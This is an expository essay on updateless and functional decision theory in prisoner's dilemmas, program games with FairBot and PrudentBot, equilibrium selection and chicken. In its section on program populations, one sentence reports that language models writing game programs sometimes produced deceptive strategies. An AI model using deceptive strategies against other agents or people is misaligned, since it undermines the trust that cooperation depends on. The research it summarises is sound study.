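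An agent that evaluates whole policies before it learns its role has no such trouble. It has an even chance of being either player, so each policy is worth the average of the two payoffs:

| As inmate | As guard | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −0.5 |

UDT1.1 picks the first policy, and both clones cooperate. The post concludes that an FDT agent that knew this game was coming would want to become a UDT agent. A commenter, Menotim, pointed to a footnote in the FDT paper where Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses policies. The post's author accepted that this version seems to solve the problem, but was somewhat disappointed that the paper's equations use a different one. Dai found the same flaw in UDT1.0 with the copying problem, and choosing policies fixes both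 theories.

The fix works for selfish agents only if they judge policies from a standpoint where they don't yet know their role. Suppose one agent knows from the start that it is the guard and values only the guard's payoff. Its best policy is for the guard to defect and the inmate to cooperate, which gives the guard 6. An agent that starts out knowing it is the inmate prefers the opposite, which gives the inmate 5. Each carries out its own half of its preferred policy, so both defect. The two agents are no longer strictly copies, because their utility functions count different payoffs.

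Dai's problem of indexical values recurs here. A selfish agent that is about to be cloned would like both clones to cooperate, but a selfish clone that already knows it is the guard would rather get 6 than 4. UDT keeps the clone to the earlier judgement, provided that its utility function was defined to count both roles. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares this standpoint to the work of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Clones were in that position before the roles were assigned. It isn't obvious why two agents that different companies built for different jobs should give weight to each other's roles, since neither had any chance of occupying the other's.

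Ignorance of roles does not always lead to mutual cooperation either. If Column's payoff for defecting against a cooperator in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is raised from 3 to 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is still each player's best response and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection. But an updateless agent that is equally likely to be either player now chooses to cooperate as Row and defect as Column, because that policy is worth an average of 2.5, compared with 2 for cooperating in both roles. If the agent turns out to be Row, it cooperates and gets 0, knowing that it would have got 1 by defecting.

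### Agents that are nearly alike

No physical agent can run UDT1.1 exactly, so two agents that both accept the theory will probably approximate it in different ways. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that these differences prevent cooperation under one reading of the theory but may still allow it under another.

The two readings differ over what it means to suppose that S = π. On the causal reading, the agent imagines setting the output of its own algorithm and works out what depends on it. If the other agent runs a different approximation, that agent's output is a separate mathematical fact that the intervention doesn't change, so a equals b in the notation above, and the agent defects. On the conditional reading, the agent asks what it would expect if it learned that its own algorithm returned "cooperate". If both algorithms approximate the same ideal, that output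 is evidence about what the ideal recommends, and so about what the other agent will do.

How good the approximations have to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose neither agent can tell in advance whether the ideal theory recommends cooperating or defecting, and each answer seems equally likely. Each agent follows the ideal recommendation with probability r, and their errors are independent. The agents then make the same choice with probability r² + (1 − r)², which gives

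a − b = (2r − 1)²

This is greater than ½ only if r is above about 85 percent. So agents that get the ideal answer 90 percent of the time should cooperate, but agents that get it 80 percent of the time should defect, even though each knows the other is trying to follow the same theory.

The post considers several ways to defend the causal reading. One is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases, such as the textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones, so that they would run the same algorithm in the simple cases. But under the post's assumptions, they would have to draw the line between simple and hard cases in exactly the same place, and agents with different amounts of computing power have no reason to. The conditional reading has weaknesses too. Two agents might start from different rough principles and only later develop into something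 like UDT, in which case their choices might hardly be correlated. An agent that approximates the theory badly might also misjudge the correlation.

Even with a settled reading, estimating a and b is hard. Dai notes that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so its correlation with another program is at least a well-defined mathematical question. Humans don't have their own source code, and Dai lists as an open problem how they should reason about such correlations.

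### Unrecognised defectors

Correlation among updateless agents also doesn't protect them from other kinds of agents. Dai's list includes a puzzle nicknamed 2TDT-1CDT, after timeless and causal decision theory. Suppose a population consists mostly of timeless or updateless agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can recognise, and its members play a single prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. The causal agents defect and do better than the rest.

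Let f be the share of updateless agents, and suppose their choices are perfectly correlated. If they cooperate, each gets 2 with probability f and 0 otherwise, which averages 2f. A defector gets 3 with probability f and 1 otherwise, which averages 3f + (1 − f), or 1 + 2f. So a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator on average, whatever the value of f.

If one updateless agent switches to defecting, though, they all switch, and everyone gets 1. They should therefore cooperate if 2f is more than 1, or f is more than ½. This is the same condition as before, because an updateless agent's cooperation raises the probability that its opponent cooperates from 0 to f.

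| Share of updateless agents | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Everyone gets if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid 5 and defecting against a cooperator paid 6, with the other payoffs unchanged, the updateless agents should cooperate whenever f is above 20 percent.

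Both kinds of agent have reason to stay as they are. A defector that became updateless would lower its payoff from 1 + 2f to 2f, because the others would carry on as before. An updateless agent considering defection has to assume that the other updateless agents would also defect, which would lower its payoff from 2f to 1. A defector that can pass unnoticed among cooperators would not choose to imitate them. This counts against one of the main arguments for these theories, Yudkowsky's claim that agents following other decision theories would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

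Any agent would have the defector's advantage if its choice were independent of the majority's and nobody could tell it apart from them. Even an updateless agent with unusual code could meet these conditions, so the advantage isn't specific to causal decision theory. If agents that earn more also multiply faster, the share of cooperators will shrink until it reaches one half, at which point the updateless agents do just as well by defecting.

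Updateless agents can do better than defectors if they recognise enough of them. Suppose a fraction f of the population is updateless, and these agents detect a defector with probability d, defect against those they detect and never mistake one another for defectors. An updateless agent then gets 2f + d(1 − f) on average, and a defector gets 1 + 2f − 2df. The updateless agents do better if d is greater than 1/(1 + f). They need to detect more than about 53 percent of defectors when they make up 90 percent of the population, and more than 62.5 percent when they make up 60 percent.

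### Programs that read each other

The extreme case of recognition is a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Ken Binmore discussed this kind of setting in the 1980s, though he still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Howard and McAfee independently described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz later observed that two CliqueBots form a Nash equilibrium. A player facing CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

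CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula in the theory of computation, so the two would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs would cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent did the same, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end.

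FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program cooperates with that one". In the idealised version, FairBot finds a proof whenever one exists, however long it is.

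FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself. Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft, using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The outcome isn't obvious, because each copy is right to cooperate if the other does, but both could also defect without inconsistency if neither found a proof that the other would cooperate.

□P means "PA has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA can prove "if P has a proof in PA, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself, though one might expect it to prove this for every P.

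Now take two FairBots that different people wrote. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". LaVictoire and colleagues give the following proof.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B. This follows directly from their code, so PA proves both □A → B and □B → A.
2. Putting these together, PA proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
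3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each half from it, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From the last two steps, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

So Peano arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself.

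Löb's theorem resolves the apparent circularity of each program cooperating because the other does. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Reasoning within PA, suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then P" also has a proof, because it is equivalent to L. It is also provable that L has a proof, since PA can check proofs. Combining these gives a proof of P, and P follows from □P → P. PA has therefore proved that if L has a proof, then P. This is equivalent to L, so PA has also proved L. PA can verify that L has a proof, so it proves P.

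Two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite rule defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout. Both do worse than two FairBots would, even though their rule makes cooperation the default.

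### Exploitation and PrudentBot

LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot meets this definition as long as PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when there is a proof in PA that its opponent does too. The definition doesn't require a program to take advantage of others. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting.

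LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a defect. They give an example, which they admit is facetious, of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return for its not mutating. They add that she might well negotiate with a virus that could predict her behaviour and adjust its mutations accordingly.

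They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The table gives the row program's payoff in each match.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
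| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To check that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so such a proof could exist only if PA were inconsistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in PA+1, a stronger system that adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

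Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, place both programs in a wider class. What a modal agent does depends only on whether certain statements have proofs, and those statements concern how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler programs. The name comes from modal logic, which logicians can use to reason about provability. FairBot's rule in this notation is

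[FairBot cooperates with X] ↔ □[X cooperates with FairBot]

A computer can work out from two modal agents' formulas what they do against each other, without searching for proofs. Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs something like its check on DefectBot. A modal agent that checks only how its opponent treats it, not how the opponent treats a third program, can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

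Researchers hoped to identify a best modal agent but found several obstacles to defining one usefully. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of its own code, shows the general difficulty for programs that read each other's code. If two CliqueBots are written in different languages, no program can match both, so none can get the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 against each of them.

### What the proof depends on

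FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different axioms. It is enough that both can prove everything provable in some common system where Löb's theorem holds and the argument goes through. LaVictoire and colleagues describe one FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and another that assumes it is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, because the proof uses only what they have in common.

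Other conditions are harder to relax. Each program must have the other's true source code, and that code must be enough to prove that each will cooperate if it finds the right proof. A version that could run in practice would search only proofs up to some length N. The result still holds if N is large enough, but a program that stops too early finds no proof and defects. LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setup, followed by the impractically long computations. They also suggest that the results may extend to agents with probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms, to the extent that those agents still rely on deduction.

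FairBot's rule also doesn't come from maximising expected utility. A program that did maximise it might search for proofs of what each action is worth and take the action with the higher proven payoff. To prove that this program will cooperate, its opponent has to show that the program won't find a proof that defecting is worth more. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that defecting is worth a million, so the opponent has to assume that the program's proof system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself. FairBot is easier to predict because one proof is enough to make it cooperate, whatever else it might prove.

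An updateless agent could still adopt FairBot's rule as its policy. The opponent's source code is an observation, and the rule assigns an action to every program the agent might observe. Whether UDT1.1 would choose it depends on which opponents are likely under the prior. Suppose the opponent is FairBot with probability p, CooperateBot with probability c and otherwise DefectBot. FairBot's rule then has an expected payoff of 1 + p + c, and always defecting is worth 1 + 2c, so FairBot's rule is better if p is greater than c. PrudentBot's rule is worth 1 + p + 2c, which is at least as good as either. But if the agent is sure that it will face DefectBot, always defecting is worth 1, the same as every other rule that defects against DefectBot. Two players who each submit DefectBot are therefore also in equilibrium, even though both can read the other's code.

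## How would they settle on one equilibrium when several exist?

When two players in a prisoner's dilemma can read each other's programs, both submitting FairBot is an equilibrium worth 2 to each player, and both submitting DefectBot is an equilibrium worth 1 to each. These are examples of program equilibria, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004 and which are Nash equilibria of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium when players choose actions, but infinitely many when they choose programs.

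### How much readable code allows

Let Row cooperate with probability x and Column with probability y, independently of each other. With the payoffs used so far,

Row gets 1 − x + 2y, and Column gets 1 − y + 2x

so a player who cooperates pays 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the players have some particular x and y in mind. Both submit the same variant of CliqueBot, which cooperates with its own copy with probability x when it plays as Row and y when it plays as Column, and defects against every other program. A player who submits anything else therefore gets at most 1. So if the plan gives each player at least 1, neither gains by leaving it.

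| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | 75% of the time | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| always | 50% of the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| never | never | 1 | 1 |

All five rows are program equilibria. Varying x and y between 0 and 1 produces every feasible pair of payoffs, meaning every weighted average of the four cells in the payoff table. Any feasible pair that gives both players at least 1 is therefore the outcome of some program equilibrium. No program equilibrium gives a player less than 1, because that player could submit DefectBot instead and get at least 1.

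Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, and the best-known ones are about repeated games. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), players who meet repeatedly can sustain a vast range of payoffs. The main limit is that nobody can end up worse off than if all the others conspired against them. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games.

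Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that the players reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player might play its part in an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the result might then be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Suppose Row submits the program that gives Row 2.25 and Column 1.5, while Column submits the one that gives Row 1.5 and Column 2.25. The codes don't match, so both programs defect and both players get 1. Either player could have got 1.5 by submitting the other's program, but if both had switched, the codes still wouldn't have matched.

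### Demski's argument about learning

Conitzer and Oesterheld want the designers of AI systems to coordinate those systems on one good equilibrium. If nobody does, an updateless agent has to choose its part in an equilibrium from its prior. Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that the agent lacks the means to do so.

Demski's argument starts from an assumption behind Nash equilibrium, that each player somehow knows what the others do. Players need this knowledge because each one's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If there are several equilibria, they can't get it just by assuming that everyone is rational. In most explanations, they get it through repetition. They meet many times and learn what to expect, or they imagine doing so, which Demski calls fictitious play.

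In Slepnev's first button game, for example, the players get $100 each if both press button 1 and $200 each if both press button 2. A player should press button 2 if the other is more than one-third likely to press it. Suppose Alice starts as if she had seen Bob press button 1 three times and button 2 once, and Bob starts as if he had seen Alice press each button twice. In the first round, Alice presses 1, Bob presses 2 and they get nothing. Each adds this round to the record. Both have now seen the other press button 2 in two cases out of five, which is more than one-third, so they both press button 2 from then on and get $200 each every round.

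If they had kept to their starting beliefs, they would have pressed different buttons forever. Demski thinks updateless agents are in this position. He compares them to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Agents that follow other decision theories may also have to move simultaneously, but they can use past observations to guess what the others will do. He writes that an updateless agent "is going in blind" and so is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in.

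An updateless agent's policy can include instructions to learn. For example, Alice could decide before the first round to press whichever button has the better record so far. Demski accepts that an updateless agent can always choose to decide later. But how well this works depends on Bob's policy, which Alice has to predict from her prior. If they meet only once, Alice has no earlier rounds to observe and can learn about Bob only by thinking about him. Demski therefore concludes that agents need to update on what they work out by reasoning, even if they remain updateless about ordinary observations. This would be a real change to the theory, since thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating.

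Demski says his argument is far from a proof. It also doesn't apply to an agent coordinating with its own copies, which share a prior and a rule for breaking ties. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result either. If Bob had started with the same record as Alice, both would have pressed button 1 in the first round, and the record would have favoured button 1 from then on.

### How a single game becomes a repeated one

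Demski finds it odd to use repeated play to explain what people do in a game they play once. If players learn from a series of rounds, they could also act in early rounds to influence later ones. He argued in an earlier post, *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, that this applies to imagined rounds too. Agents that reason about each other by imagining how the game would go are in effect playing a repeated game.

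Repetition gives agents new ways to cooperate. A player using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma counts 90 percent as much as the one before. The average payoffs per round, weighted in this way, are:

| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |
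| **Always defect** | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is no longer the best response to every strategy. The game is now a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one, and a player should choose grim trigger if the other player is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. Demski describes this as limited progress, because the agents now have to avoid the bad equilibria instead of finding a way to trust each other. The table also leaves out nearly all the strategies possible in a repeated game. With those included, the folk theorem applies, and rational players can reach almost any outcome.

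He finds grim trigger in FairBot as well. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem. One can also compute what such programs do by imagining a series of rounds, in each of which a statement counts as proved if it was true in every earlier round. The programs' real behaviour is whatever they settle into. FairBot cooperates in the first round, because there are no earlier rounds, and continues for as long as its opponent has always cooperated, so two FairBots cooperate in every round. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in the first imagined round and defects in all later ones, so in the real game it defects.

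This method also gives an answer in a less obvious match, between FairBot and a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. In the first round every statement counts as proved, so FairBot cooperates and the other program defects. After that, FairBot can no longer prove that the other program cooperates, and the other program can no longer prove that FairBot defects, because each did the opposite in the first round. So from the second round on, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

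*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves the same outcome for versions of the two programs that only look for proofs up to a certain length, which had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in either program produces the other program. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so swapping them in both programs must also swap both actions. But this only makes the programs trade places, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

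Demski's reading of FairBot is an analogy, and he isn't sure how far it goes. It suggests that even agents that rely on pure logic can be understood as learning from a kind of experience. It also makes FairBot look less special. FairBot is his best model of how updateless agents might agree to cooperate, but on this reading it is a version of grim trigger, which is only one of the many equilibrium strategies in a repeated game.

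### What populations of programs settle on

If learning selects an equilibrium, we should be able to observe it. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and the FairBot with limited proofs, and found every equilibrium among them. They used the same payoffs as here, except that mutual defection paid 0 and cooperating with a defector paid −1. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperated and got 2 each. In the second, both always defected and got 0. The third was a mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperated 11 times out of 18 and got 1.5 on average.

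They then simulated populations in which programs met at random and became more common if they earned more than average. With eight programs, every population ended in full cooperation, and with a different set of ten, 97.5 percent did. In most of the eight-program runs, FairBot coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three all cooperate with each other, so a player who picks any one of them does well against someone who picks another.

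Conitzer and Oesterheld report less encouraging results. In their experiments with standard learning algorithms, the players usually learned to defect, both in repeated games and in program games. The results may differ because Duclaux and colleagues included a program that searches for proofs in the initial population, whereas a learning algorithm would have to discover one. None of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs holds out for 2.25 against 1.5, so the simulations don't show what happens when players want different cooperative equilibria.

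The result also depends on how well the programs can see each other. In another set of simulations, each program received only an imperfect signal about its opponent and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80 percent confidence, and the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. (These figures are for signals based on how programs behave. Signals based on how similar their code looks gave different thresholds.)

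Language models can also write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading models do this in pairs and in evolving populations, and followed how their programs changed over repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the player's own payoff and some were deceptive.

All of these players had many rounds in which to adjust. An updateless agent that meets another only once could simulate such a population and play the strategy it expects to win there. This would help it predict its opponent's move only if the opponent runs a similar simulation with similar programs in it.

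### Oracles that all the agents consult

Some researchers have tried to build the choice of equilibrium into the tools that agents use to predict each other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary machine that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. If a program asks what it is about to do and then does the opposite, any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random.

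If several agents consult the same reflective oracle and each maximises its own expected utility, they play a Nash equilibrium, because the oracle's predictions are correct and each agent responds to them as well as it can. Demski liked this in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* because agents predict each other in the same way as they predict everything else.

But several different oracles can be correct about the same game. In the button game, if an oracle predicts that Alice and Bob will both press button 1, they do, and the same is true for button 2. An oracle could also give each of them a one-third chance of pressing button 2. Both are then indifferent between the buttons, and the oracle's random answers can keep the chance at one third, so they win about $67 on average. The agents reach an equilibrium because they share an oracle, and that oracle determines which equilibrium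 they reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, every reflective oracle leads to mutual defection, since defecting is the best response to any prediction.

Researchers designed cooperative oracles to select better equilibria. Agents that consult one still maximise their own expected utility and play a Nash equilibrium. But, as Demski described it, the equilibrium is close to Pareto-optimal among the Nash equilibria, meaning that hardly any other equilibrium would be a Pareto improvement on it. With a cooperative oracle, Alice and Bob would press button 2, and stag hunters would hunt the stag. Demski saw it as a way to extend UDT1.1's coordination to agents with different goals. It wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. It also wouldn't settle who swerves in chicken, since neither driver's preferred equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on the other's.

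Slepnev was initially excited about reflective oracles but lost interest when he realised that the oracle would need "a will of its own" to get players anything better than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. It would have to pull them towards good outcomes, which he regarded as imposing a solution from above. All the agents also have to consult the same oracle, and it isn't obvious how agents built separately would come to share one.

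### Agents that learn to predict each other

Reflective oracles also help with a problem about learning. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them over a repeated game, and always play the best response to their current beliefs. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to what the others are really doing, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

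*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice has a list of policies that Bob might follow, and Bob has one for Alice. Alice's best response to her list may not be on Bob's. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, so his own best response may change to one that isn't on Alice's list. If she adds that, her best response may change again. The lists have to be rich enough to contain the best responses to themselves. Earlier researchers used reflective oracles to construct such lists. The paper instead constructs a prediction model that can reason consistently about a world containing other agents that use the same model.

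The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study also predict their own actions. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, the agents come close to what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected to other agents' choices, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs.

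This result is about reaching some equilibrium, and the priors still influence which one. If an agent's prior treats its own choices as unconnected to anyone else's, it behaves exactly like the players Kalai and Lehrer studied. Beliefs about things that never happen can go uncorrected. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that never changes its behaviour because it is convinced that any change would be catastrophic, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Their agents learn by updating on what they observe, so the result supports Demski's claim that agents need to learn to reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how an agent could reach one from its prior alone.

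### Kosoy's proposal for arbitrary games

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Vanessa Kosoy (2015) tried to remove the bad program equilibria by changing the game. She was looking for a standard that a good decision theory should meet in any game, including asymmetric ones. She started from causal decision theorists who can rewrite themselves beforehand and know that others will read their code. These agents are playing a program game, so they also face too many equilibria. Her example is a CliqueBot that cooperates with its copies with probability p. Two such bots are in equilibrium for any p, and each gets 1 + p.

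Her first step borrows from physics. Instead of always taking the best action, each player takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(expected utility of a ÷ T)

where T is a "temperature". At high temperatures players often make mistakes, and at low ones they rarely do. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always worth 1 more, a player cooperates 27 percent of the time at T = 1 and 0.7 percent of the time at T = 0.2. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that players can approach as the temperature falls to zero. In the program game, she believes, this removes the pair of DefectBots. Some programs do just as well as DefectBot against DefectBot and better against others, so they have the advantage as long as opponents occasionally do something else.

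The CliqueBots survive for every p above zero, including the pair that gets only 1.1 each. Kosoy describes such a program as an endless tower of threats. It threatens to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, to defect against anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on. She therefore cuts the tower off at some level. Nothing then backs up the highest threat, so the players have no reason to make it, which in turn removes their reason to make each threat below it.

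At the first level, each player submits a rule for replying to the other player's action, which may involve tossing m coins. The rules reply to each other repeatedly, and the long-run results determine the payoffs. Kosoy believes that only one kind of rule survives in the prisoner's dilemma. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it answers defection with defection except with probability 1/2^m (one in eight for three coins), when it cooperates. Two players with this rule will eventually both cooperate, and after that neither ever defects, so both get 2.

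This selects mutual cooperation without requiring identical code, but the players must be able to predict each other's rules and must be playing the same modified game, with the threats cut off at the same level. If more than one equilibrium survives the cooling, they must also expect the same one. In reply to a comment, Kosoy said that the result fails if the players would do better on average when one cooperates and the other defects than when both cooperate. This would be the case if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 3.

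Kosoy presented this as an informal summary that needed more work. She hadn't proved that mutual cooperation is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, and she left open whether the method leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes in other games. She also thought a decision theory based on the method would be somewhat unnatural, because it would have to treat opponents' actions as a special category.

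### Where decision theory stops

Slepnev doubts that any device of this kind will settle which equilibrium to choose. In the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he said that game theory will never reduce to decision theory, and likened the attempt to going back from Einstein to Newton. He meant his result about players with the same utility function to mark the limit of what can be reduced, and he thought it a good sign that the prisoner's dilemma falls outside that limit. He recalled telling one of the FairBot researchers, before they published, that their approach would lead to "a zoo of solutions" with no single best one, and years later he thought it had.

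In a comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued more generally that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. Another commenter added that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on whom you meet. In the program game above, the best reply to a player who insists on 2.25 is to submit that player's program and accept 1.5. But someone who always does this gets only 1.5 against a player who would have agreed to 2 each.

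Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but he didn't think this was the difficulty, because no strategy works in every environment for a single agent either. A single agent can still use decision theory to find the best strategy given its uncertainty about the environment, and he found that satisfying. He wanted the same for games, with other agents treated as another source of uncertainty. He complained that UDT didn't give him a way to think about games at all, and he used coordination mainly as an illustration.

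The reply was that game theory applies however players reason, even to side-blotched lizards, which come in three mating types and don't reason about strategy at all. It therefore limits what any decision theory could achieve, since no player can reason its way out of a situation on its own. This is a good reason not to expect a decision theory that wins every game. But it doesn't explain how two agents that meet once, without the many generations the lizards had, would come to expect the same equilibrium.

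Demski tentatively suggested that agents might learn to be updateless. Such an agent would learn from experience which policies it would have wanted to choose in advance, rather than starting with a fixed prior and keeping it. For example, it would learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski was unsure whether this would help several agents coordinate.

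## What happens when updateless agents play chicken?

Players who expect different equilibria miss a prize in the button games, but in chicken they can crash. As before, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the one who swerves gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight.

### Against a driver who reads the policy

An updateless driver, Ann, does well against an updateful driver who can read her policy, because she commits to going straight and his best response is to swerve. Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an updateless agent can bully others in this way, or commit not to respond to bullies. He assumes, as is usual in game theory, that players can find out each other's strategies.

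Ann can do better by going straight even if the other driver sometimes misreads her policy. Suppose he reads it correctly with probability r and gets it backwards otherwise. Going straight is then worth r − 10(1 − r), or 11r − 10, and swerving is worth −r, so Ann should go straight if r is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Being able to predict the other driver is a handicap in chicken. A comment under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that even a rock can beat any intelligent opponent if it is resting on the gas pedal. (This works only when the cars drive at each other. If they drive towards a cliff and the last to brake wins, the rock loses because it never brakes.) An updateless agent can likewise commit to not swerving whenever it expects, based on its prior, that the other driver is paying attention. If both drivers do this, they crash.

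### Choosing from a prior

Now let Bob, the other driver, be updateless too. Neither driver sees the other's policy before choosing, so Ann has to rely on the probability s that her prior gives to Bob's swerving. *Game Theory*, a chapter of a textbook on rational choice, treats this as an ordinary decision under uncertainty in which the unknown facts happen to be other people's actions. Ann's two options are worth

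straight: s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−10) = 11s − 10

swerve: s × 0 + (1 − s) × (−1) = s − 1

Going straight is better than swerving if s is above 0.9. The threshold is this high because she gains only 1 by going straight if Bob swerves but loses 9 if he doesn't. If a crash had a payoff of -100 instead of -10, she would need to be 99 percent sure that Bob would swerve.

Suppose Ann is 95 percent sure that Bob will swerve. Her expected payoff is 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so she goes straight. If Bob is equally sure that Ann will swerve, he goes straight too, and both get −10. Both calculated correctly, but each started from a prior that assigned only a 5 percent chance to what the other was certain to do. They may have formed that prior from sensible evidence, such as long experience with updateful drivers, who usually give way. If each had been only 80 percent sure, both would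 have swerved and got 0.

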